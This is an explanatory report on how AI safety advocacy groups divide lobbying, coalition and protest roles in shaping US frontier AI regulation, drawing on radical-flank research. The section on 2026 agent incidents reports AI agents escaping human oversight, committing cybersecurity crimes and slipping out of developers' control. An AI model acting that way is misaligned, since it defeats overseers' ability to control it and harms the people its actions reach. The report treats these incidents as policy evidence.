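# How safety-focused and activist groups divide roles in shaping AI regulation

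## Who is trying to shape AI rules, and what does each want?

Most advocacy on AI regulation concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The current debate took shape in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the think tank CSIS, OpenAI was then publicly asking for licences for powerful models, the European Union was hurrying to fit generative AI into its AI Act, and governments met for a landmark safety summit. The US federal government later moved away from regulation and opposed state rules for fear of slowing the industry. California, New York and Illinois passed frontier AI laws anyway. Congress had passed no such law by November 2026, though several rival proposals were before it.

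People who press for AI laws often divide their work into an inside game and an outside game. In the inside game, they work with or within the institutions they want to change, for example by drafting a bill, briefing an official or taking a job at an AI company. In the outside game, they put public pressure on those institutions through protests, mass letters or boycotts. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article from late 2025, describes a field that had mostly worked behind the scenes and had begun to organise publicly only in the previous two years.

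### The groups that lobby and draft

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund makes its case largely on national security grounds. It is a 501(c)(4), a type of US non-profit that can lobby far more freely than a charity. Its priorities are American chip manufacturing, the security of computing hardware, malicious use of AI and US leadership in international cooperation. These can appeal even to legislators who have no interest in runaway AI.

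Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) works on both current harms and catastrophic risk. Brad Carson, a former congressman, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded it in late 2023. Its 2026 plan for federal regulation, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would have a regulator write minimum safety standards and government examiners check that companies meet them. Companies would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their own AI research.

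Encode started as a youth organisation and now builds coalitions. Qureshi's introduction to an interview with Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, lists conservative family groups, bereaved mothers, screen actors and safety researchers among the group's partners. Encode sponsored California's frontier AI law, SB 53, with the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, according to a California Assembly bill analysis. (In Sacramento, a bill's "sponsor" is an outside group that promotes it, not the legislator who authors it.) The Secure AI Project has a narrower focus than Encode and works on policy to prevent severe harm from advanced AI.

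The Future of Life Institute is harder to place because it both campaigns and funds other campaigners. It organised a public statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human ability across most fields, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates the launch to 22 October 2025. The institute has also paid for a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign in the United States, and Encode lists it as a funder.

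### The groups that want a pause or a ban

PauseAI wants a binding international treaty to pause the development of more capable AI systems until stated safety conditions are met. It is a federation of more than fifteen national groups that march, email their representatives and sometimes brief them. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leadership.

ControlAI wants an international ban on superintelligence and pursues it mainly by meeting with lawmakers. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, reports more than 300 such meetings and 120 lawmakers who publicly support the group's campaign statement. The group talks only about extinction because it thinks people who merely dislike AI will settle for half-measures once the drawbacks of a ban become clear.

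The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in California, favours building an "off switch", the technical and legal means to restrict dangerous AI worldwide, and then using it for an internationally coordinated halt. Two of its leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Stop AI, a protest group, also opposes superintelligence but directs its anger at AI companies.

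### The companies, their critics and the opponents of regulation

By July 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all called in writing for regulation of frontier AI, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. They have a fair claim to be heard because they know the systems best, and ARI itself concedes that developers have the deepest technical expertise. But their support also raises the suspicion of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it to suit itself. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* objects that OpenAI asked for duties that a rich laboratory already performs but a smaller rival would need a new department to meet.

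That objection also helps opponents of regulation, who argue that new duties slow development. In California, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (US political committees that may spend without limit on elections but may not coordinate with candidates), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, a senior figure at OpenAI. Brockman was funding efforts to defeat advocates of regulation less than a year before OpenAI published its own plan for federal rules, so it is hard to treat "the companies" as a group with a single position.

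Another camp gives priority to present harms, such as deceptive political advertising, misuse of personal data, and badly designed systems that make decisions about people. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) complain that Senator Chuck Schumer held nine private forums that gave technology executives extraordinary access and people harmed by AI systems little. Bills on all these subjects then failed. Hickok and Rotenberg think the secrecy contributed, while Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. The bills' failure is consistent with both explanations. The camps overlap more than their disputes suggest. For example, Hickok and Rotenberg wrote to Schumer in 2023 jointly with Encode, then called Encode Justice.

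| Actor | Main demand | Usual tactic | Target | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Chip and computing security, safeguards against misuse | Briefings, meetings of experts and lawmakers | Congress | Donations; its home page names no funder |
| ARI | Binding federal standards, checked by government | Policy blueprints, joint letters | Congress | Omidyar Network, Coefficient Giving, individuals; no corporate money |
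| Encode | State and federal safety laws | Bill sponsorship, coalitions | State legislatures, Congress | Foundations, individuals; no corporate money |
| Secure AI Project | Rules against severe harm | Bill sponsorship | State legislatures | Unconfirmed |
| Future of Life Institute | Conditional prohibition of superintelligence | Open letters, advertising | Public, governments | Private donations |
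| PauseAI | Pause by treaty | Lawful protest, mass emails | Legislators in several countries | Grants and donations |
| Stop AI | No superintelligence | Protest | AI companies | Unconfirmed |
| ControlAI | International ban on superintelligence | Briefings | Lawmakers in Britain, Canada and the US | Donations |
| MIRI | International halt | Research, books, testimony | Governments, public | Private donations |
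| Frontier developers | National rules, on terms they help to write | Model bills, lobbying | Congress, White House | Own revenue and investors |
| Critics of present harm | Open hearings, privacy law, safeguards on high-risk systems | Testimony, letters | Congress | Varies by group |
| Opponents of regulation | Few new duties, fewer state laws | Election spending, trade associations | Candidates, legislators | Technology investors and companies |

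### Radical demands and confrontational tactics

These groups can be called radical for their demands or for their tactics, and the two are easy to confuse. PauseAI's demand would stop the central project of some of the world's richest companies, but the group forbids its members to break the law. ControlAI asks for at least as much, and mostly lobbies policymakers directly, with briefings like those a trade association might give.

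Activists with much the same demand differ in how confrontational they are. In 2025 Michael Trazzi went on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices. He told Transformer that a short PauseAI protest had left him frustrated and that pressuring a company means "actually being annoying". A hunger strike can be lawful and still be far more confrontational than a march. Late that year OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from an activist, reportedly a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence.

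A movement's radical flank is the part whose demands or tactics are more extreme than those of its moderates. The distinction between demands and tactics matters for any claim about a radical flank, because extreme demands and extreme tactics may affect everyone else differently.

How much a group demands also depends on the occasion. In September 2026, the Future of Life Institute and Malo Bourgon of MIRI signed a letter to the Senate that asked for mandatory standards and audits but did not mention a ban. They may regard such rules as a first step, or as the most they can get. The range of demands itself also changes. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that William Lawrence, newly elected to the House from Michigan, had called for a pause on AI development, though his campaign focused mainly on local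 data centres.

### What the rules would do

Transparency rules require a developer to publish how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. California's SB 53 does this and also protects employees who report risks. New York's RAISE Act adds a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. Such rules leave technical choices to the people who understand the systems, and legislatures have been willing to pass them. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that their weakness is verification, because California can hold a company to its own promises but has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers or the attorney general's suspicions to learn of a breach.

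Illinois requires an independent audit under SB 315. ARI's blueprint distinguishes compliance, which is whether a company follows its published safety framework, from adequacy, which is whether that framework is good enough. A company that promises little could pass every compliance check. ARI would let private verifiers take on compliance work gradually. Government examiners would start alone, then work alongside one verifier whom the company picks. Eventually, two verifiers could examine the company, one chosen by the company and one by the government. The government would still do some of the examinations and would always judge adequacy itself.

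Licensing goes further, because developers need permission before they act. ControlAI has proposed one licence for training models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps used in training, a rough measure of scale) and another for data centres above a certain computing speed. ARI's rules would not require a licence. They would start at 10²⁶ operations, ten times ControlAI's threshold, and apply only to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on training.

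OpenAI and Anthropic published different plans for federal AI regulation in June 2026. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the main difference is that Anthropic proposed testing modeled on aviation, with government power to block or reverse a release, while the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block anything. Anthropic's later draft bill sharply limits that power. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could act, only through a federal judge, and only against a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

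Meanwhile, the Trump administration had taken ad hoc steps. In June 2026 it effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. Americans for Responsible Innovation called this a de facto licensing scheme.

Liability lets courts hold a developer responsible for harm it has caused. It needs no new agency, but a lawsuit comes after the harm, which is too late if the damage exceeds what the developer can pay. Senators have discussed a related "duty of care" that would apply earlier. Under it, the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

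A pause is the only one of these tools that would stop development across the board. The strongest argument for it is that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligent system, so rules that only manage its arrival don't address the main problem. Critics usually reply that China would carry on. PauseAI agrees that no country should stop alone, which is why it wants a treaty, and argues that calling the race unstoppable helps make it so. Miotti and colleagues acknowledge that countries would forgo economic and military advantages, and might have to pay or pressure others into joining.

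All of this also involves preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. ARI wants floor preemption, a federal minimum that leaves stricter state laws in force. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

### How large the field is

In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, then head of a Washington lobby group called the Center for AI Policy, tried to count the people working on AI governance in the United States. He went through organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles and sorted staff by job title, counting a "policy analyst" as a researcher and a "government relations associate" as an advocate. He split managers and support staff between the two groups. He arrived at 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate.

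Green-Lowe admits that his result is approximate. He left out technical alignment researchers, government employees, most professors and the ten people at his own organisation, and he did not publish the list, which makes errors hard to find. Job titles also mislead, since some researchers brief officials. To account for this, he assumed that every researcher spent a tenth of the week on advocacy and was half as effective as a professional advocate, and the ratio was still near three to one. He also had a stake in the answer. He concluded that donors should fund more advocacy, and his own group had failed to win money from the usual donors and faced closure within 30 days.

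No newer count of the whole field seems to exist, but the 2026 figures for individual organisations are small. Encode listed ten staff. ControlAI had the equivalent of about one person briefing the US Congress, who met 18 members and more than 90 offices in five months. It says $50 million a year would pay for about 18 such people, along with much else, and give it roughly a 10% chance of achieving a ban. The 10% estimate comes from a funding appeal, which is a reason for some scepticism. PauseAI says it has run on less than $600,000 in total since 2023, and in mid-2026 it expected its money to last until October. Leading the Future started with more than 160 times PauseAI's three-year total.

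### The agent incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, a wave of incidents involved several AI agents at once. Agents are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In a letter to the Senate dated 16 September, safety and consumer groups wrote that models had escaped human oversight and even committed cybersecurity crimes, and that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The groups had reason to stress the danger because they were campaigning for a law. According to Baker Botts, none of the incidents that the leading laboratories had disclosed by early November had caused widespread deaths or a billion dollars of damage. But advocates could now point to real cases of loss of control, which had until then been mostly an argument about the future.

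OpenAI contacted congressional offices on 9 September to urge action, and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, set out a strategy that included mandatory national safety rules and global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities", according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. A week later, 20 organisations wrote to the Senate, citing the summer's incidents as grounds for standards that government sets and companies cannot waive. The signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

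OpenAI and Anthropic had both published their plans for federal rules by 10 June, early in the summer, so the incidents did not create the demand for such rules. The incidents' effect on voters is harder to judge. In one exit poll at the November midterms, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, but the question covered both rogue agents and electricity bills.

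## Why might dividing roles work better than acting alike?

The groups that wrote to the Senate together in September 2026 usually campaign differently. People who defend a division of roles think groups with different demands and methods can get more than they would by acting alike. This isn't obvious, because a shared demand would give legislators one message instead of a dozen and let a small field pool its money.

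Most of the theory comes from studies of the American civil rights and environmental movements. Its central idea is the radical flank effect, in which a movement's radicals help or hurt its moderates by changing how much support they receive or what they obtain. The sociologist Herbert Haines developed the idea in a 1984 article on civil rights funding and a 1988 book. But groups can also divide roles without any of them being radical.

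### Different audiences

A legislator's lawyer wants workable bill text, an engineer at an AI company wants a technically sound argument, and most voters want to know what could go wrong and who would be responsible. One organisation is unlikely to be good at all of this, because it would need very different kinds of staff and its reputation with one audience would affect how the others saw it.

Hoffman (2009), in *Shades of Green*, mapped such differences among 69 large US environmental groups by looking up their corporate partners. He calls the 25 groups with no partners, including Greenpeace, "isolates". "Mediators" such as the Environmental Defense Fund, at the other extreme, worked with companies in many industries. Groups with business ties had average budgets of $24.3 million, compared with $7.6 million for the rest. But Hoffman treats influence as running both ways, so a group that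 can influence its partners is also open to their influence. Isolates escape that pressure and can state the movement's goals most boldly, though they generally have to rely on others to put those goals into practice.

*The Varied Work of Challenger Movements* (Bertels, Hoffman and DeJordy, 2014) added interviews with senior managers and a more detailed map of the same movement. Some groups mainly connected environmental organisations with each other, others linked them to companies and foundations, and some had no connection to the main network. A group's position and identity shaped what work it could do, and either could hold it back. Bertels and colleagues also describe "indirect work", which they think may affect how well direct attempts to change institutions succeed. If they are right, a group that never meets an official may still help or hinder one that does, though they offer this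 as theory rather than a measured effect.

Supporters also hold a group to its role. When Greenpeace began working with companies in a less confrontational way in the mid-1990s, its members and employees objected. It restored its image in 1995 by raiding the Brent Spar oil installation in front of the media.

Specialisation works only if different things persuade different audiences and the message meant for one audience doesn't undermine the message meant for another. The second condition is hard to meet in politics because officials read the same news as everyone else.

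The best statistical support comes from Olzak and Ryo (2007), in *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement*. They measured how varied black civil rights organisations were each year with an index, S = 1 − Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of organisations with a given main goal or tactic. S is the chance that two organisations picked at random differ in that respect. When tactics were more varied, the federal budget for the Commission on Civil Rights tended to be larger the following year. More varied goals were not associated with a larger budget, but they were followed by more protest. Olzak and Ryo suggest that policymakers notice a movement's tactics, while potential members care more about its goals. The budget result rests on 32 yearly observations of one movement and one small agency, so it is only weak evidence that a mix of methods helps.

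### Setting the agenda

Radicals can get people talking about a subject that politicians would otherwise ignore. In a review of earlier research, *The Radical Flank Revisited* (Grandy and Hiatt, 2023) gives the example of Occupy Wall Street, whose anarchist positions made it easier for more moderate socialists to put income inequality on the political agenda.

Dividing roles only works if activists draw attention to the issue rather than to their own behaviour, and if the issue isn't already getting enough attention without them. A protest about losing control of AI probably added more in 2023 than in the autumn of 2026, when the agent incidents had already brought the subject before the Senate. Somebody also needs to have a usable proposal ready, since public interest may fade before a bill can be written.

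### Looking moderate by contrast

A demand can look mild beside a more extreme one. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) once seemed radical to many Americans, but it looked moderate after the Black Panther Party appeared with its armed community patrols. Haines's argument depends on this shift. According to *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, Morgan's (1990) review of Haines's book, Haines treats "radical" as a relative term and thinks that the arrival of more radical alternatives led white Americans to support groups they had earlier distrusted.

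Haines tested this using figures on the outside income of seven civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970, from the cautious National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee. The moderates' income generally rose from 1957, while the two most radical groups lost income after 1965. He also pointed out that Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 during a racial crisis, and that these laws met long-standing demands of the moderates.

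Morgan found serious gaps in Haines's income data. Haines had estimated or lacked 46% of the figures, and had none for the Black Panthers or the Black Muslims, although they were among the radicals who supposedly made the other groups look acceptable. Even complete data would not rule out the possibility that support for civil rights was growing anyway and new donors chose the organisations they knew best.

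Contrast can also fail. Moderates can come to look as extreme as the radicals, which Grandy and Hiatt call a comparison effect. According to a study they cite, the British media portrayed moderate animal rights activists as no different from radical ones, which made the activists much less effective. So the audience has to notice the radicals and still be able to tell the moderates apart from them. The two groups' demands probably also need to concern the same issue. A duty to publish safety plans looks modest beside a ban on superintelligence, but the ban does little to make a privacy law look modest.

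### The threat of something worse

Radical groups can make a moderate demand look more reasonable by contrast, and their threats can also make it riskier to refuse. When the Rainforest Action Network organised protests and a boycott against Staples over suppliers linked to deforestation in Indonesia, the company chose to cooperate with the Environmental Defense Fund instead. Staples could relieve some of the pressure by dealing with a group it found acceptable.

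Baron, Neale and Rao (2016), in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, built a formal model of this kind of bargain. A confrontational activist threatens firms with a harmful campaign, and a firm can avoid it by reaching an agreement with a cooperative activist. One firm cares only about profit and the other already regulates itself. Behaviour in the model depends on whether activists favour one firm, whether people realise that one activist's threat benefits the other, and whether each activist cares about its own achievements or the combined total. Baron and colleagues then ran an online experiment to estimate how much these factors matter.

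Firms offered more to work with the cooperative activist when the confrontational one could do more harm. The self-regulating firm offered less, and the confrontational activist threatened it with a milder campaign. If AI companies are similar, a developer with a reputation for caution may be able to make peace with activists by offering less than its rivals.

The threat also benefits the cooperative activist, who doesn't have to make it, so economists would call it a positive externality. Donors in the experiment responded by moving money from the cooperative activist to the confrontational one, and moved more when the activists cared about their combined achievements. Haines found that money in the 1960s moved towards the moderates instead. This may be because donors in the experiment wanted to fund pressure, while many donors in the 1960s wanted to fund an alternative to the radicals.

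The model is about firms, but its reasoning could also apply to a legislator, as in this invented example. Suppose that backing a moderate AI bill does a legislator 4 units of political damage, through lost donations and irritated local employers. If nothing passes, a harsher rule may come later and do 20 units of damage. When the risk of the harsher rule is 5%, the expected damage from inaction is 1 unit, so the legislator lets the bill fail. If campaigners or an accident raise the risk to 30%, the expected damage rises to 6 units, so the legislator backs the same bill and it passes.

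Now suppose that voters or donors associate the bill with the radicals, and that this adds 3 to the cost of backing it. The bill then costs 7 while inaction still costs 6, so the bill fails again. The radicals have created pressure for a deal, but their association with the bill keeps it from passing unless they push the risk above 35%.

The example also assumes that the moderate bill settles the matter. If there would still be a 15% risk of the harsher rule afterwards, backing the bill costs 4 plus an expected 3, again more than 6, even with no taint from the radicals. In general, the legislator should back the bill when

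20 × (p − q) > 4 + a

where p is the risk of the harsher rule without the bill, q is the risk that remains with it, and a is the added cost of association with radicals.

Each term is a condition for the threat to work. The harsher rule has to be a real possibility, which is doubtful for a global pause but less so for strict liability or limits on data centres after a disaster. The moderate deal has to make the harsher rule less likely, and a movement's determination can weaken that effect. ControlAI, for example, wants the public not to settle for half-measures, but a legislator who believes the campaign will continue regardless has less reason to concede one. The moderates also have to avoid most of the blame for the threat they benefit from.

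Government agencies may react differently again. Grandy and Hiatt studied opposition to US hydroelectric projects from 1987 to 2019 and found that combining radical and moderate tactics helped opponents more when regulators had wide discretion. When regulators had little discretion, the effect reversed. They argue that officials with more discretion are more exposed to public criticism of their decisions, so protest threatens the agency's reputation and formal objections then give it something to act on. ARI's proposed regulator would write its own standards, while Anthropic's draft bill leaves the Commerce Department very little discretion, so by this reasoning protest would be more useful under ARI's plan. But licensing dams is very different from regulating frontier AI, and neither AI plan was in force.

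### Credibility through separation

Both contrast and threat depend on outsiders seeing the moderates as separate. Chenoweth and Schock (2017) describe research on the Texas women's movement, where moderates publicly distanced themselves from radicals. Because outsiders could see this conflict, it helped the moderates appeal to political elites and reach their goals.

Separation can also arise when one group leaves negotiations. In the late 1990s the Sierra Club decided to oppose all logging on federal land, which shut it out of talks with the government. According to Hoffman, this gave other environmental groups more bargaining power.

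Moderates also need some distance from industry. In 2003 the *Washington Post* published an exposé of the Nature Conservancy's dealings with companies. A federal inquiry and an independent audit followed, and the charity had to distance itself from many of its corporate board members. ARI and Encode take no corporate money, which protects them from part of this problem, but critics could still accuse them of being too close to other activists.

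A single organisation can sometimes play both roles, one after the other. In 2007 the Environmental Defense Fund staged protests and filed lawsuits against coal-fired power plants planned by the energy company TXU. When it was invited to join negotiations over a buyout of the company, it hired an investment bank to advise it. This approach may work best for an organisation with money, lawyers and a long record, and few AI groups have all three.

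### Elmore's case for an outside game in AI

Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, applied many of these ideas to AI in a 2023 essay. She had come from animal advocacy, which she thought balanced inside and outside work well. In her view, AI safety used only half of the available methods because of its history. The field grew up when the danger of advanced AI was outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that mainstream politics takes seriously. Only quiet work inside institutions could make progress then, and it suited the technical people the field attracted. Elmore argued that after ChatGPT, the field could talk to the public but was failing to do so.

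She expected outside pressure to strengthen people inside. Her example was ARC, a non-profit that tested frontier models and had to worry that companies would deny it access. If the public were angry enough, companies might beg ARC for an evaluation to quiet their critics. She saw something similar in animal advocacy, where food companies are more willing to make welfare commitments if the alternative is a protest or a secretly filmed raid on a farm.

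Elmore also argues that a call for a pause moves the starting point of the debate from continued development to no development, so licensing, for instance, looks like a concession to industry. She doesn't think advocates need to supply a detailed policy, since legislatures will rewrite any draft and the public's role is to make clear what the law should achieve.

The objection she heard most was that unruly campaigners would damage the standing of people who worked with companies and officials. She accepted that this could happen, but expected the danger to shrink as more people formed their own opinions about AI and stopped judging the whole field by one member. She noted that in the animal movement, the Good Food Institute could celebrate an investment by the meat producer Tyson Foods while the Humane League campaigned against it.

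That example shows that the two approaches can coexist, but not that either group got more because of the other. AI companies may also find it harder than food companies do to give way to radicals, since a meat producer can treat animals better and still sell meat. But this also gives AI companies a reason to prefer moderates. Elmore herself worried most about politicisation. She wrote that if Donald Trump adopted the slogan "Pause AI", his opponents might turn against the idea overnight. She thought AI would become politicised with or without advocates, and that a broad coalition was the best protection.

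### Does working as a moderate improve one's judgement?

Dividing roles may also change what people in each role believe. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, argued this in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025). He mainly uses "moderates" to mean people who try to get AI companies to adopt fairly cheap safety measures, and "radicals" to mean people who want major changes in how governments deal with AI.

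Shlegeris argues that moderates' audiences give them better conditions for thinking than radicals have. Company staff know a great deal about AI and about their employers, so a moderate who wants to persuade them needs to get the details right. Policymakers and the public mostly know less and have little time, so a radical has to compete for their attention and gets less useful criticism. Shlegeris thinks the effect is large, and radicals often seem to him careless thinkers who are too fond of their slogans. But he also finds radical activism promising, and he says that better conditions for thinking are not in themselves a strong reason to believe that moderates are right.

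In a long discussion of the post on the forum LessWrong, under the heading *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, one commenter observed that nearly all the advantages would apply even more strongly to a physicist. Moderates may reason well only because they have picked an easier question. Finding out what a company would do on a small safety budget is easier than finding out how to change the governance of AI, but not necessarily more important.

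Another reply distinguished moderate beliefs from moderate strategies. Someone can think AI will probably kill everyone and still decide small changes at companies are the most useful thing to work on. Shlegeris's argument is mostly about strategies, so it doesn't support calling an estimate of the danger wrong because it is extreme.

Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked moderate beliefs directly, claiming that moderates select for opinions that sound reasonable. He pointed to a well-known forecast whose median date for advanced AI was around 2050. Other commenters replied that he had the forecast's date wrong and had misdescribed a second report, and that a few poor predictions are weak evidence about moderates in general. They were right about that, but his broader suspicion that respectable people avoid alarming conclusions doesn't depend on those two reports.

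The objection that matters most for regulation is that people who spend much of their time with company staff become friends with them and find it harder to believe that those staff are doing harm. The commenter who raised it thought this was the most basic force behind regulatory capture. A PauseAI volunteer who had worked in machine learning also rejected the picture of activists as careless radicals. The volunteer said that a recent campaign had focused on particular testing commitments that, in the campaigners' view, Google DeepMind had broken, and that the organisers had considered how the company's staff would feel. But the volunteer did struggle to have real conversations with people at frontier laboratories.

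The participants in this exchange offered only personal experience and selected examples, which isn't enough to show which role does more damage to a person's judgement. But the two roles do seem to put different pressures on people. A movement with both moderates and radicals could therefore catch more of its own mistakes, if the two groups keep talking to each other. Moderates who avoid radicals to protect their reputation give up some of that benefit.

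### Did anyone plan the division in AI?

Hoffman thinks groups with different roles can coordinate explicitly or implicitly. In his example, Friends of the Earth might threaten to protest against an office supply company that sells too little recycled paper, and the World Resources Institute could then help the company develop recycled products. The plan works whether the two groups agree on it or each knows what the other is likely to do.

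In AI, the division seems to come mostly from genuine disagreement about how far to go. Elmore described how radical demands could help moderate ones, but she also considered a pause the best outcome in its own right. There seems to be no public evidence that the groups assigned each other roles.

Groups may not have needed to plan their division of roles. Olzak and Ryo found that civil rights organisations became more varied as their number grew, up to about 127 organisations for goals and 108 for tactics, after which variety declined. They argue that new groups in a young movement look for goals and tactics that others haven't taken up, and that competition later makes groups more alike. AI advocacy is still small enough to be at the earlier stage. But an unplanned division can leave large gaps. Green-Lowe's figure of 3.6 researchers for each advocate would be a strange ratio to choose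 when planning a campaign to change the law.

Radicals are a more convincing threat when they sincerely disagree with moderates, because they really want what they ask for. Their sincerity also means that moderates can't call them off. Planning the division of roles could solve that problem, but if legislators learned that the same people directed the protest and the polite briefing, they would have little reason to reward the moderates for being different.

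Shared funding creates a weaker form of the same risk. Because the Future of Life Institute helps fund Encode, an opponent of an Encode bill could easily suggest, however unfairly, that backing the bill means backing the institute's prohibition on superintelligence. In the worked example, sharing a funder increases the harm from association.

There is still a good case for a common funder, which can see which roles nobody is filling and pay for pressure that benefits groups other than the one applying it, much as donors did in the experiment by Baron and colleagues. But the groups that depend on it may all start to want the same things. Francis (2019), in *The Price of Civil Rights*, traces a substantial change in the NAACP's agenda partly to its biggest funder, the American Fund for Public Service. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant complained that the AI safety funder Open Philanthropy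 often gave no reasons for its decisions, which left people to guess what it liked. This is one person's account, but it is plausible that a powerful funder can make groups more alike without telling them what to do.

Staff and social circles overlap too. Researchers who move between think tanks, campaigns and AI companies bring useful knowledge with them, but their moves make it harder to persuade a suspicious legislator that these organisations are independent. Shlegeris, Yudkowsky and the main organiser of PauseAI UK argued about moderates and radicals on the same public forum, where an opponent could quickly find them all and present them as a single movement. Their long disagreements there are also some of the best evidence the moderates have that the separation is real.

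## Does a radical wing help or hurt the moderates?

Public support for moderates usually rises slightly when another group in their movement uses disruptive or violent tactics, as long as people can tell the two groups apart. Support for the disruptive group tends to fall by much more. The evidence comes from experiments and surveys on protests about climate, animals and other environmental issues. None of the studies described here tested a group that campaigns on AI, so they can only inform a guess about AI groups. Since late 2025, AI groups have also had to respond to threats and violence.

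### Radical tactics and radical demands

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tried to separate a radical group's demands from its tactics. In two online experiments, American participants each read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate one. The researchers randomly varied the first group's demands and tactics, so some participants, for example, read about radical demands pursued peacefully, while others read about modest demands pursued aggressively. The description of the moderate group stayed the same.

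The first experiment, with 1,116 participants, used a farm animal group that wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to eating animals. The group either held marches and teach-ins or blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over streets and meat trucks, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. The second experiment, with 1,656 participants, used a climate group that wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. In the aggressive version, activists damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

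Radical tactics raised support for the moderates from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the animal experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 out of 100 in the climate experiment. Both gains are about 0.14 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from each condition, the one who had read about radical tactics would support the moderates more strongly about 54% of the time. In the animal experiment, radical tactics also lowered support for the radicals themselves by 0.95 points, about four times what the moderates gained.

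Radical demands had no detectable effect on support for the moderates in either experiment, although they did even more damage to the group that made them (1.93 points in the animal experiment). This is awkward for AI campaigners, because PauseAI and ControlAI are radical mainly in what they ask for. These results don't support Elmore's argument that a call for a pause makes licensing look like a concession. But they don't refute it either, because the participants were rating a group, while a legislator may have to choose between a compromise and something harsher.

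The test of demands was also weaker than the test of tactics. In the climate experiment, aggressive tactics raised participants' ratings of how radical the group's tactics were by 46 points out of 100, while the radical demand raised ratings of how radical its demands were by only 26. A more extreme demand might have had more effect. The two kinds of radicalism may also combine poorly. In the animal experiment, radical tactics gained the moderates 0.42 of a point when the radicals' demands were modest, but only 0.05 when their demands were radical too. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.064), and the climate experiment showed a weaker version of it, so it may be chance. If it is real, moderate AI groups may benefit less from activists who break the law when those activists also want to stop AI altogether.

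Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method favoured a positive result. Participants read about the moderates straight after the radicals, which made the contrast hard to miss. With a longer gap, people might have distinguished less clearly between the two groups.

### Violence, shared history and sympathy

Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, gave participants invented newspaper articles about two environmental groups. In one version both groups were peaceful, in another both were violent, and in the third the larger group was peaceful and the smaller one violent. This let the researchers measure how the contrast affected each group.

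In the first experiment, 485 people in Britain read about two groups campaigning over a university's catering. When a group was violent, its activists harassed people and injured a security guard. Support for the peaceful group averaged 4.12 on a seven-point scale when the other group was violent and 3.36 when both were peaceful. The difference was 0.50 standard deviations, more than three times what Simpson and colleagues found. Support for the violent group was no lower when the other group was peaceful than when both were violent.

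The second experiment found almost the opposite. Its 455 American participants read about a local campaign against fracking. The violent activists rioted, vandalised the mayor's house and destroyed company property. The moderates gained only 0.16 standard deviations in support, which could easily be chance, while support for the radicals was 0.54 standard deviations lower than when both groups were violent.

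The American article presented the two groups as halves of one movement that had split over tactics, whereas the British one mentioned no shared past. Dasch and colleagues suggest that this history may have affected the results. That is plausible, but the two cases also differed in country, cause and violence.

Prior sympathy may also have affected the results. In the American experiment, participants who cared about the environment supported the moderates more when the other group was violent, while those who didn't care did not. However, the difference between these two kinds of participant was not statistically significant (p = 0.107). Almost everyone in the British sample was sympathetic, which might help explain the larger gain there. If so, a radical flank mainly shifts support among people who already agree with the movement.

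### Keeping a public distance

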